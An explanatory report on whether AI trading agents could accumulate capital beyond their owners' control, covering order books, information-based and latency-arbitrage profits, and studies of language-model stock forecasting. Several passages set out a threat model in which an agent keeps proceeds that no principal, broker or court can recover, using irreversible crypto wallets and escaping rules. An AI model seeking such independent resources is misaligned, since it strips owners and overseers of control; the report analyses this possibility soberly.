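# Could AI agents build up their own capital by trading on better information?

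## Markets, trading agents and what independent capital would mean

In automated trading, computer programs buy and sell financial assets without a person entering each order. Programs have placed a large share of the orders on the major stock and futures exchanges for about two decades, and a few firms whose programs were slightly faster or better informed than others have earned very large profits. An AI agent is a newer kind of program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, here including placing trades, without a person approving each one. An agent that traded well might in principle earn such profits for itself. It would then have money that no person effectively controlled, which it could spend on computing power, services and hired labour.

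Trading is an obvious way for an AI agent to try to build up its own capital, because the work is entirely digital, other traders usually cannot see who placed an order, and any profit comes directly as money. But making a steady profit is hard, partly because of how markets set prices.

### One small trade

Most stocks, options and futures trade through an order book, the exchange's computerised list of orders that have not yet found a match. Hasbrouck (2024), in *Securities Trading*, gives an example that looks like this if every order is for 100 shares:

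| Orders to buy | Orders to sell |
|---|---|
| $20.05 | $20.15 |
| $20.04 | $20.18 |
| $20.04 | $20.18 |
| $20.03 | $20.20 |

The bid is the highest price anyone is offering to pay, here $20.05. The ask is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell, here $20.15, and the spread is the 10 cents between them. Traders measure small differences in basis points, which are hundredths of one per cent, so this spread is about 50 basis points of the price. That is wide. A one-cent spread on a $200 stock is half a basis point.

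Suppose a trader reads a company announcement before most people have digested it and concludes that the share is worth about $20.50. She could bid $20.10 and wait, but a seller might never come, so she buys 100 shares at the ask of $20.15, for $2,015. Other buyers catch up, the bid rises to $20.45, and she sells for a profit of $30, a return of about 150 basis points. If she had changed her mind immediately and sold at the original bid of $20.05, she would have lost $10. An edge is an advantage in information, forecasting or speed that gives a trader a positive expected profit after costs. In this stock, a forecast worth less than 50 basis points gives no edge to someone who pays the full spread.

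Buying more shares makes it harder. To buy 400, she would have to take every sell order in the table, at an average price of almost $20.18, and the cheapest offers would be gone. Price impact is the amount by which a trader's own orders move the price against her.

The seller at $20.15 may well have been a market maker, a trader who posts a bid and an ask at the same time and tries to collect the spread. Buying 100 shares at $20.05 from one customer and selling them at $20.15 to another earns $10. If the buyer has understood the news first and the shares soon sell for 30 cents more, the sale costs the market maker $30, as much as three of those round trips earn. This loss from trading with someone who knows more is called adverse selection, and market makers widen their spreads to cover it.

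A trader can also profit from bad news by selling short. She might borrow 100 shares and sell them at $20.05. If the ask then falls to $19.75, she buys them back, returns them and keeps $30 minus the cost of the loan. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator, warns in its guidance on short selling that a short seller's losses have no limit because the price can keep rising, whereas a buyer can lose only what she invested.

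Leverage is the size of a trader's positions relative to her own capital. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* on margin accounts explains that a customer must pay in full for whatever she buys in a cash account, but can borrow from the broker in a margin account. If she puts up half of the $2,015 and borrows the rest, her leverage is two. Before interest, the $30 gain is then 3 per cent of her own money instead of 1.5 per cent, and a 30-cent fall in the price loses her the same 3 per cent.

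One good trade is weak evidence of skill. Volatility, the standard deviation of returns, measures how widely returns vary around their average. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by that volatility. Its namesake, the economist William Sharpe, describes it in his list of *Articles and Papers* as "return per unit of risk". Suppose the trader averages 5 basis points a day above the risk-free rate, with a daily volatility of 50 basis points. Over a year of 252 trading days, she averages 12.6 per cent above the risk-free rate. Her annual volatility is only 7.9 per cent, because volatility grows with the square root of time when daily results are independent. Her Sharpe ratio for the year is 1.6.

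Making more independent bets raises that ratio. If she splits her money across ten unrelated trades a day, each as good as the old one, her average return stays at 12.6 per cent, but volatility drops to 2.5 per cent and the ratio rises to 5. This is why trading firms care so much about tiny edges that they can repeat. Leverage does not raise the ratio, because doubling every position doubles both the return and the volatility.

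The ratio also indicates roughly how long a record must be before luck becomes an unlikely explanation. A common rule of thumb is that the Sharpe ratio times the square root of the number of years should exceed two. That takes about a year and a half at a ratio of 1.6 and sixteen years at 0.5, so a few profitable weeks are usually weak evidence that an AI agent has skill.

### Four kinds of automated trader

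A fixed-rule algorithm carries out a strategy that a person wrote. It might buy whenever a price drops 2 per cent below its ten-day average, or split an order for 50,000 shares into small trades through the day to limit the order's effect on the price. Such a program can be complex, but it does not change its strategy when the market changes.

High-frequency trading (HFT) is automated trading with very short holding periods, in which reacting quickly is a main source of profit. Many HFT systems also follow fixed rules, but their speed sets them apart. Hasbrouck notes that exchanges measure latency, the delay in handling an order, in milliseconds or microseconds. If the company announcement had contained a machine-readable number, an HFT system would probably have bought the shares at $20.15 before the trader finished reading the headline.

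Reinforcement-learning traders find their strategies by trial and error. In *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, the economist Itay Goldstein treats this as the main break with earlier algorithmic trading, because the programs develop strategies their human owners would not have envisioned. His example is Q-learning, in which the program keeps a table estimating how much each action will eventually pay in each market state. After each trade, it blends the old estimate with the new result. Suppose the estimate for "buy after a small price rise" is $2, the latest result is $12, and new results get a weight of one tenth. The new estimate is 0.9 × $2 + 0.1 × $12, or $3. In the full method, the result includes both the immediate profit and the estimated value of the position the program finds itself in next. A second setting determines how often the program tries something other than its current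 best action, and that rate normally declines as the estimates improve.

The programmer still chooses what counts as success. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical reward, each period's return divided by its volatility, which trains the program to hold smaller positions when prices swing more. Maximising this reward is close to maximising a Sharpe ratio.

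A language-model agent works from text, so it can read the announcement, compare it with last quarter's figures, estimate a value of $20.50 and send the order through a broker's software interface. *SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of AI agents in commerce, defines an autonomous financial agent as one that keeps access to assets or payment credentials over time, plans and executes transactions independently, needs no human approval for each one, and deals with outside systems such as exchanges. This definition excludes "co-pilots", which wait for a person to confirm, and chatbots that give financial advice but cannot trade.

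A large language model typically needs seconds to work through a problem, so it cannot win a high-frequency trading race by itself. Its possible edge is in reading and judgement. But a language-model agent can also write a fixed-rule program that trades at machine speed, and rewrite it overnight, so the whole system can trade faster than the model reasons. Reinforcement-learning traders and language-model agents both count as AI agents in the sense used above, provided nobody approves their individual trades, but a program that only executes fixed rules does not.

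People in the business disagree about how soon AI agents will matter. St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts*, reports that traders expect the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships to keep them in work for a while. In crypto, Alex Svanevik, head of the blockchain analytics company Nansen, expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028, according to Ang (2026) in *Who's trading your crypto?*. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, and they are talking about different markets.

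### Richer owners, dominant firms and money beyond recall

Talk of AI "accumulating capital" runs together three outcomes that differ in who has the money at the end.

In the most ordinary case, an agent makes its principal richer, meaning the person or organisation that it acts for and that legally owns the account. Finance has long let one party trade with another's money. Hasbrouck describes how a fund manager decides what to buy and sell, while a custodian, typically a bank, holds the assets for the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own them. This prevents the manager from sending the proceeds of a sale to a personal account. For small investors, the custodian is usually the broker. An AI agent with permission to trade in such an account is in roughly the same position as the fund manager. So are the AI agents of the retail broker Robinhood, however skilled they are, and Advisor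 Perspectives is blunt about their skill in the title of *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026).

A second possibility is that one firm runs thousands of good agents and comes to dominate its markets. That would concentrate wealth, and perhaps political influence, in few hands, a serious matter for competition authorities and financial regulators. But the firm's owners and managers could still switch the agents off, and a court could freeze its bank accounts.

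Independent resources are money or assets that an agent can direct and that no person or organisation can in practice take back. The amount does not matter. Fifty billion dollars in a trading firm's account would not qualify, because the firm can take it back, but even fifty dollars would if nobody could recover it from the agent. Legal ownership does not matter either, because an owner who has lost the only password still legally owns the money but cannot recover it.

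An AI agent holding its own capital is less far-fetched with cryptocurrency than with bank accounts alone. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, identify two features of cryptocurrency that matter for AI. Transfers are irreversible, and anyone can create an account without registration or identification. The paper lists unstoppable autonomous agents among the possible dangers, but treats it as an open research question which of these threats are realistic. A wallet is not enough to make an agent independent. If somebody else administers the agent's server, they may be able to copy the wallet's key or shut the server down.

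In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish an agent that depends on a human sponsor from one that funds itself, meaning that its expected revenue at least covers its running costs, including model calls, tools, computing, transaction fees and failed attempts. An agent that spends $40 on all this to find the $30 trade above still needs a sponsor. They say that even a self-funding agent remains easy to stop as long as it depends on one host. They accept that fully self-sovereign agents do not yet exist but consider them a near-term possibility, largely because the separate components are already available. That is a reasonable argument for taking the idea seriously, but much weaker evidence that anyone could combine the components into an agent that covers its costs.

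An AI agent is unlikely to start with capital of its own, independent of any principal. It would more likely gain control of capital that belongs to a principal who is getting richer or a firm that is growing. A principal whose agent does well has reason to give it more money and check it less often. A firm with thousands of agents may reach a point where its managers can no longer follow what the agents do with the firm's assets. Owners could then gradually lose control without deciding to give it up, though they might also hand it over on purpose.

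### What would have to hold

An AI agent can gain independent resources through trading only if five conditions hold at the same time. These are easier to meet on a small scale, because an agent that only has to pay for its own server needs far less from a market than one trying to rival a trading firm, and it attracts less attention.

1. **An edge.** The agent must know something, forecast something or react to something better than the traders on the other side, by enough to cover the spread, fees and its own running costs.
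2. **Enough capacity.** Capacity is the amount of capital a strategy can use before price impact and competition remove its profit. In the small order book above, $8,071 bought every share on offer.
3. **Compounding without ruin.** The agent must reinvest its profits for long enough to matter, and no run of losses may empty the account along the way. An account that loses half its value has to double to get back to where it was.
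4. **Lasting control of the proceeds.** The money must stay under the agent's direction even when the principal, a broker, a computing provider or a court wants it back.
5. **Rules that do not bind.** Identity checks, limits on position size, margin requirements, disclosure duties and market-abuse law must all leave the agent room to trade, because they do not apply to it, because it can comply with them, or because nobody manages to enforce them.

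## How better information becomes trading profit

An AI agent can have an informational edge only if market prices don't reflect some useful information. The efficient-markets hypothesis, associated with the economist Eugene Fama, holds that prices fully reflect all available information. In *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980), the economists Grossman and Stiglitz showed that this cannot be right if information costs anything to get.

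A share price cannot keep reflecting everything analysts could discover. If it did, an analyst who spent $1,000 on research would do no better than someone who traded at the market price without it. She and other analysts would stop paying for research, and the price would no longer reflect it. A market where nobody does research cannot last either, because the first person to resume it would profit easily.

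In their model, anyone who pays a cost c learns one part of a share's payoff, and the rest is unknowable. Traders who do not pay can still learn from the price, because informed buying pushes it up. They cannot learn everything this way, because random changes in the supply of shares also move the price. Each additional informed trader makes the price more revealing and takes some of the gains from trading with the uninformed. Traders keep becoming informed until the informed, after paying c, do no better than the uninformed.

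In equilibrium, then, the information is worth exactly what it costs. In the model, the variance of the payoff for someone who sees only the price is e^(2ac) times the variance for someone who bought the information, where a measures how much traders dislike risk and c is the cost of the information. If a × c is 0.05, the uninformed face about 10.5 per cent more variance. If the cost falls to a tenth, the gap shrinks to 1 per cent. More noise does not widen the gap, because it attracts just enough informed traders to cancel the effect.

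Everyone in the model pays the same amount for information. A trader who could get the same information for less would keep the difference. An AI agent could do this by reading company filings for a fraction of an analyst's salary, but the advantage lasts only while most competitors still pay more. Once information becomes cheaper for everyone, market prices become more accurate and trading on information earns less.

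### What one informed trader can earn

The traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model ignore their own effect on the price. Kyle's *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading* (1985) made that effect central, and its model has become the standard way to put a dollar value on private information.

The simplest version has a single round of trading. One informed trader knows exactly what a share will be worth, a value called v. Noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to that value, such as needing to pay a tuition bill. Competing market makers set the price after seeing the net total of all orders, but they cannot tell who sent which order.

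Before trading, the market makers know only that the share's value, v, has mean p₀ and variance Σ₀, so its standard deviation is √Σ₀ dollars. The noise traders' net order, u, has mean zero and a standard deviation of σᵤ shares. The informed trader sees v but not u, and chooses an order of x shares.

Heavy net buying is a sign that the informed trader may be buying, so the market makers raise the price in proportion:

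p = p₀ + λ(x + u)

The coefficient λ is how much each share of net buying raises the price. Competition among the market makers drives their average profit to zero, so the price must equal the best estimate of v given the orders they see.

The informed trader expects the noise to average out, so she expects to pay p₀ + λx and to earn (v − p₀ − λx) × x. A bigger order earns a margin on more shares but makes all of them dearer. Her best order is (v − p₀)/2λ, which on average moves the price halfway to the true value. The market makers anticipate this strategy, and only one value of λ is consistent with both sides' behaviour:

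λ = ½ · √Σ₀ / σᵤ

Her expected profit, before she learns v, is:

½ · σᵤ · √Σ₀

If everyone expects a share to be worth $20, with a standard deviation of 50 cents, and the noise traders' net order has a standard deviation of 10,000 shares, then λ is ½ × $0.50/10,000, or $0.000025. Every 1,000 shares of net buying therefore raise the price by 2.5 cents. The informed trader's expected profit is ½ × 10,000 × $0.50, or $2,500.

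If the trader learns that the share is worth $20.50, she buys 10,000 shares at an expected price of $20.25 and expects to make 25 cents on each, or $2,500 in total. Buying 5,000 would earn her $1,875 on average. Buying 20,000 would raise the expected price to $20.50, so she would expect no profit.

Her profit depends on the noise traders' orders. If they happen to sell 10,000 shares, the market makers see a net order of zero and leave the price at $20, and she makes $5,000. If they buy 10,000, the market makers raise the price to $20.50 and she makes nothing. The market makers break even on average, so her profit comes from the noise traders.

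Her profit therefore depends as much on the amount of uninformed trading as on the quality of her information. If σᵤ doubles to 20,000 shares, she can trade twice as much at the same prices, and her expected profit doubles to $5,000. In a stock where σᵤ is only 100 shares, her expected profit from the same perfect knowledge is $25. Uninformed trading may also fail to hide her orders. *Trading on Long-term Information*, a Bank of Canada study, raises the possibility that fast traders use machine learning to infer when informed investors are buying, then buy alongside them and take some of their profit.

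The formula does not include her wealth, so extra capital does not help her once she has the roughly $200,000 the trade requires. To earn more, she needs to know about more stocks. The same knowledge of 400 such stocks would be worth $1 million per round of trading, and a program that can follow hundreds of companies at once has an advantage over a single analyst in gathering it.

In practice nobody knows a share's value exactly. *Noise and Competition in Strategic Oligopoly* (Dridi and Germain, 2000) extends Kyle's formula to a trader whose signal contains a random error. The result amounts to multiplying the profit by the correlation between the signal and the true value. A correlation of 0.1 would earn $250 in the example, even though such a signal explains only 1 per cent of the variance in value. Weak forecasts can earn this much because market makers stand to lose less to a poorly informed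 trader. They move the price less in response to orders, so she can trade as many shares as a perfectly informed trader would. The model omits fees and running costs, which would reduce the $250.

### When others know the same thing

Now suppose that N traders all learn v. Each allows for how her own order moves the price against her, but ignores how it moves the price against the others. Together they trade too much for their own good, much as rival producers can flood a market. Their total expected profit, which Dridi and Germain give as a benchmark, is:

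√N/(N + 1) · σᵤ · √Σ₀

With the same share and the same noise trading as before, it works out like this:

| Informed traders | Average price move towards true value | Total expected profit | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 2 | 67% | $2,357 | $1,179 |
| 10 | 91% | $1,437 | $144 |
| 100 | 99% | $495 | $5 |

One rival cuts the first trader's profit by more than half. With nine rivals, she makes less than 6 per cent of what she would make alone, even though her information is just as good.

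Many copies of one AI model, working for different people, would be in much the same position. If one firm ran all the copies, it could make them trade as a single trader and keep the whole $2,500, so N is the number of independent decision-makers. If the copies work for different people and don't collude, their profits depend on how closely their opinions agree.

In *Autonomous Market Intelligence*, Chen and Pu (2026) tested how consistently a leading US model rates stocks by asking it to rate each of 30 stocks about 350 times. When they split the ratings for the same stock and day into two random halves, the averages of the halves had a correlation of 0.94. Single ratings from the main study were noisier, with a rank correlation of only 0.63 with the averages from the repeated test. Single ratings therefore differ a fair amount, but people who each ask the model many times and average its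 ratings will get nearly the same result.

They will also make the same mistakes, which reduces their profit. Suppose ten traders each have a signal whose error varies as much as the share's value. If the errors are independent, Dridi and Germain's formula gives a total profit of $1,720. This is more than ten perfectly informed traders would make, because the orders of traders with independent errors overlap less. If all ten make the same error, the total is only $1,016. Independent errors slow the decline in total profit as more traders join, but don't prevent it. In this case, the total is highest with three traders.

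Competition also makes information enter the price faster. In a second version of Kyle's model, trading continues through the day. A lone informed trader spreads her orders out, so her information enters the price gradually, with the last of it arriving only at the close. *Long-Lived Private Information and Imperfect Competition* (Holden and Subrahmanyam, 1992) puts several traders with the same information into that kind of market. They trade so aggressively that most of what they know enters the price very rapidly, and as the time between rounds shrinks to zero, all of it enters at once. They hurry because, as *Alpha Decay* (2016) explains, a trader who waits risks a competitor moving the price first.

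Traders with different signals race to trade only on the information they share. Back, Cao and Willard (2000) found that, after some point in the day, prices reflect less information when such traders compete than when there is a single informed trader. An agent with unusual data or an unusual model might therefore still have information to trade on after the initial rush.

There is at least one exception to the rule that competition hurts informed traders. *Competition and Collusion Among Strategic Traders Who Face Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Malikov and Prokopev, 2025) describes a model in which the market maker knows how volatile noise trading is, but the informed traders do not. If they are uncertain enough, each one expects to earn more by competing than the whole group would by colluding, because colluding traders cut their orders so sharply. This result requires a market maker who understands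 the order flow much better than the informed traders do. It calls for some caution in reading the table, but it does not justify expecting a hundred copies of an AI model to prosper.

### Where an AI agent's information could come from

In Kyle's formula, √Σ₀ stands for what the trader knows and the market makers do not. The formula is the same however she learned it, but how she learned it greatly affects how many rivals she will have.

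A language model can most easily gain an advantage by reading public text faster or more widely than other traders. Anyone can read annual reports, but few investors read the footnotes of 4,000 of them on the day they appear. An agent that does may briefly be the only informed trader in some obscure stock. It loses the advantage when enough others have read the same information, which might take seconds for a headline number and days for a technical appendix.

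An agent might also forecast better from facts everyone already has. It could combine a supplier's delays, a competitor's price cut and a change in interest rates into a more accurate estimate of next quarter's earnings. Rivals cannot look up that estimate, so this advantage can last longer than one gained by reading the news quickly. But if the agent's skill comes from a commercial model, rivals can use the same model.

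A trader who has facts that others lack is closest to Kyle's lone insider. An agent could buy an exclusive dataset, learn something through its principal's business, or call several hundred shops to ask whether a product is selling. A smarter model is less of an advantage here, because reasoning cannot fully replace an observation that nobody else has made. Insider-trading law prohibits trading on some of the most valuable facts.

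### Predicting returns from the news

In the best-known study of machine reading, *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) gave GPT-4 news headlines about 4,123 US companies and asked whether each headline was good or bad for the company's share price. The headlines dated from October 2021 to May 2024. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have memorised what happened next.

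Lopez-Lira and Tang (2024) use the headline "Cigna Calls Off Humana Pursuit, Plans Big Stock Buyback" as an example in their slides. The model rated it as bad news for Humana, with the explanation that Humana's shareholders could lose the takeover premium. A program that only looked for positive words might have counted Cigna's buyback as good news for Humana.

For overnight headlines, portfolios built on GPT-4's answers got the direction of the market's first reaction right on 93.3 per cent of days. Nobody could have profited from that reaction, because prices had already jumped by the time a trader could act. But a trader could try to profit from a slower drift in the same direction over the next day or two. Lopez-Lira and Tang simulated a strategy that bought the good-news stocks, sold the bad-news stocks short and rebalanced every day. It returned 34 basis points a day before costs, with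 a Sharpe ratio of 2.97. The ratio was 1.66 with the older GPT-3.5 and negative with most of the basic models tested.

Trading costs could easily wipe out this return. If the strategy opens and closes a long and a short position every day and pays the full spread on each, a spread of 17 basis points cancels the 34-basis-point return. The drift was strongest in small stocks, where spreads tend to be wide. It was also strongest after bad news, and trading on bad news means selling short and paying to borrow the shares. In the 2024 slides' version of the results, the short side supplied 29 of the 38 basis points of daily return. Lopez-Lira and Tang conclude that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could exploit the pattern in practice.

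The speed of adjustment also depended on the kind of news. Almost all of the price adjustment to earnings reports and clinical trial results, which many professionals watch for, came immediately. Prices adjusted more slowly to executives' trades in their own companies' shares and to presentations at specialised conferences. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument, since traders could still profit where the information took more effort to interpret.

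The strategy's performance fell steadily as language models spread:

| Period | Annualised Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|
| October–December 2021 | 6.54 |
| 2022 | 3.68 |
| 2023 | 2.33 |
| January–May 2024 | 1.22 |

Lopez-Lira and Tang call this suggestive evidence that adoption was removing the edge, which seems about right. The standard error of an annualised Sharpe ratio is roughly 1 with a full year of data, 1.5 with five months and 2 with three, so the overall fall is only slightly larger than chance could easily explain. The cause is even harder to establish because, as *Generative AI and Asset Management* points out, researchers have little data on which investors use generative AI. Lopez-Lira goes further in i3-invest's *Basic ChatGPT Strategy Vulnerable to Arbitrage*, saying that the basic strategy has probably already stopped working, though it might do better in less efficient markets.

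Predicting the whole market from news looks less profitable. *ChatGPT and Deepseek* (2025) uses ChatGPT to sort news into good and bad, then shifts money each month between the stock market and a risk-free asset. The strategy's Sharpe ratio is 0.51, compared with 0.30 for holding the market.

More recent evidence on individual stocks is stronger. Chen and Pu had an AI model search the web every night and rate each company in the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies, from −5 to +5. From April 2025 to January 2026, a simulated portfolio that bought the 20 top-rated stocks each morning and held them until the next morning gained about 50 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for the index. The draft's text reports a return of 18.4 basis points a day beyond what standard risk factors explain, and a Sharpe ratio of 2.43. Its tables show 33.4 basis points and 3.23, so the exact size of the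 effect is unclear. Both daily returns are far larger than the spreads on these stocks, which averaged about 2 basis points.

The stocks the model rated lowest did not do significantly worse than average, in the statistical sense. In the headline strategy, by contrast, trading on bad news had been more profitable than trading on good news. Chen and Pu suspect that bad news is harder to interpret than good news because companies present it in a favorable light and social media adds noise.

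The results for the winners call for caution too, because the regressions cover only 158 trading days. At a Sharpe ratio of 2.43, that is slightly too few to rule out luck by the usual rule of thumb. The portfolio also weights companies by market value. The typical company in the index was worth about $15 billion and the largest about $5 trillion, so on some days a single very large company could have made up most of the portfolio.

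If the result is real, a language model could still find an edge in large, heavily traded stocks two years after the simple headline strategy had faded. The newer method demands more of the model, which has to decide what to look for and weigh conflicting sources. But Chen and Pu ran it through an ordinary chatbot's website, and anyone with similar access could copy it. By Grossman and Stiglitz's reasoning, an edge this cheap to acquire should shrink as more traders acquire it.

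## How speed becomes profit, and why few firms collect it

In Kyle's model, the informed trader profits because she knows something the market makers do not. On a modern exchange, a trader can also profit from information that everyone receives at the same moment if her order arrives first. In latency arbitrage, she trades at an outdated price before others can trade on it or withdraw it. An advantage of a few millionths of a second can bring in a large income this way, and most of that income goes to a handful of firms.

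### A race for one outdated quote

Suppose a market maker bids $20.05 for a stock and offers 100 shares at $20.15, so the midpoint is $20.10. The stock belongs to a large index. When futures on that index suddenly rise in Chicago, every fast firm's program calculates that a share is now worth $20.25.

For a moment, the offer at $20.15 is out of date. Anyone who buys the 100 shares gains about 10 cents on each, or $10. The market maker's computer receives the same futures price and sends a message to cancel the offer. Three other firms send orders to buy at $20.15. Such orders are usually marked "immediate or cancel", meaning they lapse if the exchange cannot fill them at once.

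All four messages may arrive within a few microseconds (millionths of a second), but the exchange handles messages about the same share one at a time. If the cancellation comes first, the three buyers get nothing. If a buy order comes first, that firm gets the shares, the other two buyers learn that their orders have expired, and the market maker learns that it was too late to cancel. The market maker then posts new prices, perhaps $20.20 and $20.30.

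A change in any price that moves closely with the share's price can start a race. It might be the price of an option on the share, a fund that holds it, or the same share on another exchange. The racing firms don't need an opinion about the company.

### Why competition does not remove the prize

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame these races on the design of exchanges. Exchanges treat time as continuous and process orders one by one, so somebody has to be first, even if every firm gets the news at the same moment and has identical equipment.

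The example above shows the core of their model. Suppose the four firms are equally fast, so each has a one-in-four chance that the exchange handles its message first. Each of the three buyers expects to make $2.50 from a race. The market maker loses $10 three times out of four, or $7.50 on average. It could have expected to make $2.50 by racing for other firms' quotes instead, so it will post quotes only if ordinary customers pay it $10 per race through the spread. A customer who trades 100 shares pays half the 10-cent spread on each share, or $5 in total, so that spread holds if the market maker serves two such customers for every race.

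With ten firms, the market maker loses nine times out of ten, or $9 on average, and gives up only $1 by not racing, so the total is still $10. Extra competitors divide the prize into smaller shares, but they don't reduce the prize or the spread.

In Kyle's model, by contrast, traders who have the same private information compete away much of their profit, because all their orders affect the single price at which they trade. In a race, the winner buys at the old price, and the losers' orders don't raise the price the winner pays.

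Firms compete on speed instead. If 100,000 such races take place in a year, the prizes total $1 million, or an average of $250,000 for each of the four firms. If a faster connection becomes available for $200,000 a year, the first firm to buy it wins every race, so the others must buy it too or drop out. Once all four have it, each again has a one-in-four chance of winning and averages $250,000 a year, but together they now spend $800,000 of the $1 million on connections. The same thing happens with the next improvement in speed.

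To trade faster, firms have bought microwave links between financial centres, undersea cables, chips with the trading rules built into the hardware, and space next to exchanges or on their roofs. Over about a decade, they went from measuring their speed in milliseconds to measuring it in microseconds and, in places, nanoseconds.

### Races on the London Stock Exchange

For years, nobody knew how much money the races involved, because ordinary market data leaves out orders that arrive too late to change the order book. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, solved this by using the exchange's message records, which include every failed attempt to trade or cancel. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain them. The records cover 43 trading days from August to October 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages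 on the shares in the FTSE 350, an index of large and medium-sized UK companies.

The researchers define a race as at least two participants acting on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market. At least one must be trying to trade, at least one must succeed and at least one must fail. Their messages must also arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been reacting to the first. The researchers set this window by adding 29 microseconds, the fastest reaction in the data, to the time the exchange took to answer the first message. The window averaged about 200 microseconds, and they capped it at 500.

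Coincidence explains almost none of the races. A typical share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day. If messages had arrived at random, it would have had about four pairs close enough together to count.

| | FTSE 100 | Next 250 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Races per share per day | 537 | 70 |
| Share of trading volume in races | 22% | 17% |
| Average value of a race | £1.95 | £1.55 |

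The average time between the first successful message and the first failed one was 79 microseconds, and the most common gap was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4 per cent of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's systems. For a typical FTSE 100 share, races took up a total of 0.043 seconds a day, and more than a fifth of the day's trading happened in that time.

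Six firms won 82 per cent of the races in FTSE 100 shares and sent the first losing message in about 85 per cent. The leading firm won 21 per cent and lost another 18 per cent. This suggests that the top firms were almost equally fast, that luck helped decide which of them won, and that slower firms rarely had a chance.

Slower firms mostly took part in races by having their outdated quotes taken by faster firms. About 90 per cent of races ended with a trade at the outdated price rather than a successful cancellation. The top six firms did 80 per cent of the taking, while other firms had posted 58 per cent of the quotes taken. Those slower firms tried to cancel during the race only 8 per cent of the time, compared with 35 per cent for the top six. A slower firm's program had probably already received notice of the trade by the time it detected that its quote was outdated.

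Market makers lost an average of 1.8 basis points on the trades they made in races and earned about 0.2 on their other trades. They have to recover the losses from other customers, and Aquilina and colleagues put the cost at 0.53 basis points of all trading outside races, or 53 pence on a £10,000 purchase. The researchers estimate that removing the races would reduce investors' cost of trading, as measured by the spread, by 17 per cent. That estimate depends heavily on the time window used to define a race, and is 7 per cent with a window of 50 microseconds and 42 per cent with one of 3 milliseconds.

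### From two pounds to five billion dollars

The average race was worth £1.85, or about half a tick (a tick is the smallest step by which a share price can change). A race at the 90th percentile was worth about £7. The winner lost money in about a fifth of races, if the shares are valued one second later.

But there were about 71,500 races a day across the FTSE 350. At £1.85 each, they were worth roughly £132,000 a day on one exchange, or 0.42 basis points of the value traded there. Applying the same rate to all UK share trading gives about £60 million a year. Applying it to the world's stock exchanges, which by this arithmetic traded around $114 trillion in 2018, gives $4.8 billion, the source of the often-quoted figure of $5 billion a year. Wider and narrower definitions of a race put the total between $2.3 billion and $8.4 billion. For 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually busy,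 the estimate rises to about $7 billion.

The worldwide total is much less certain than the London measurements, because it assumes that every stock market has races at London's rate. The US rate may well be higher, since trading in each share is split among many more venues there. The total also leaves out futures, currencies, bonds and options, and its data are eleven years old. It is good enough to show that the races are worth billions of dollars, but not how many billions they are worth in 2026.

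These sums are also before costs. If all races were worth the same and the leading firm won 21 per cent of them across the UK, it would take in about £13 million a year. That would be a good income for a small company, but it isn't much for a firm that has to pay for the fastest equipment in the world.

### Faster than the next firm

*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) studied what speed is worth to individual firms. It used data from the Swedish financial regulator that identify the buyer and seller in every trade in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014. It followed 16 HFT firms, which earned money from market making and other strategies as well as from races.

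To measure a firm's speed, they found cases where somebody traded against one of its waiting orders and the firm then made an aggressive trade in the same stock, on the same exchange, within a second. They recorded the time between the two trades. To capture the firm at its fastest, they used the value that only 0.1 per cent of its times in a month fell below. By this measure, the leading firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014.

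The firms' results varied enormously:

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading revenue per day (Swedish kronor) | −7,572 | 6,990 | 61,354 |
| Annual Sharpe ratio | −1.5 | 1.6 | 11.1 |

At a Sharpe ratio of 11.1, eight trading days are enough, by the usual rule of thumb, to make luck an unlikely explanation. The median firm's ratio is no better than that of the imaginary stock trader with one good bet a day. These figures exclude fees and running costs, so some of the weaker firms probably lost money in Sweden.

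A firm's profit depended more on its speed rank than on its absolute speed. After allowing for differences in how firms traded, firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day. A place in the top five added 15,500, and being the single fastest added another 24,600, for a total of about 51,000. Once the analysis included rank, a firm's reaction time in microseconds had no clear further effect. The fastest firms earned more because they got to more of the opportunities, while their profit per krona traded was no higher.

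Fast firms may also be better run, which would make speed look more valuable than it is. To check, Baron and colleagues examined two occasions when Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange offered faster colocation, a service that lets firms keep their servers in the exchange's data centre. Three firms moved up the speed ranking around the upgrades and four moved down. Average revenue rose from 9,500 to 52,800 kronor a day for those that moved up, and from 31,600 to 32,800 for those that moved down. This suggests that speed raises revenue, but seven cases are very few, and firms that were already improving may have been keener to upgrade.

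Over the five years, the fastest firms became much faster while average revenue per firm showed no clear trend, as the arms-race model predicts. Revenue stayed about as concentrated as in a market split equally among three firms, and a firm that did well one month usually did well the next.

In their first month trading a stock, newcomers earned 1,900 kronor a day less than established firms in the same stock, and in their second month they earned 3,050 less. They were also slower, by 44 milliseconds in the first month and 135 in the second. On each day of the first month, they were 1.4 percentage points more likely than established firms to abandon the stock. Over a month of trading, that difference alone would be enough for about a quarter of them to leave.

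### The cost of entry

Company accounts give some idea of what firms spend to keep up. In the filings that Baron and colleagues collected, Virtu, one of the largest HFT firms, spent about $69 million on communications and data processing in 2014, or 10 per cent of its trading revenue. GETCO, a rival, increased its spending on the same item from about $43 million in 2009 to $91 million in 2012, while its trading revenue fell by almost half.

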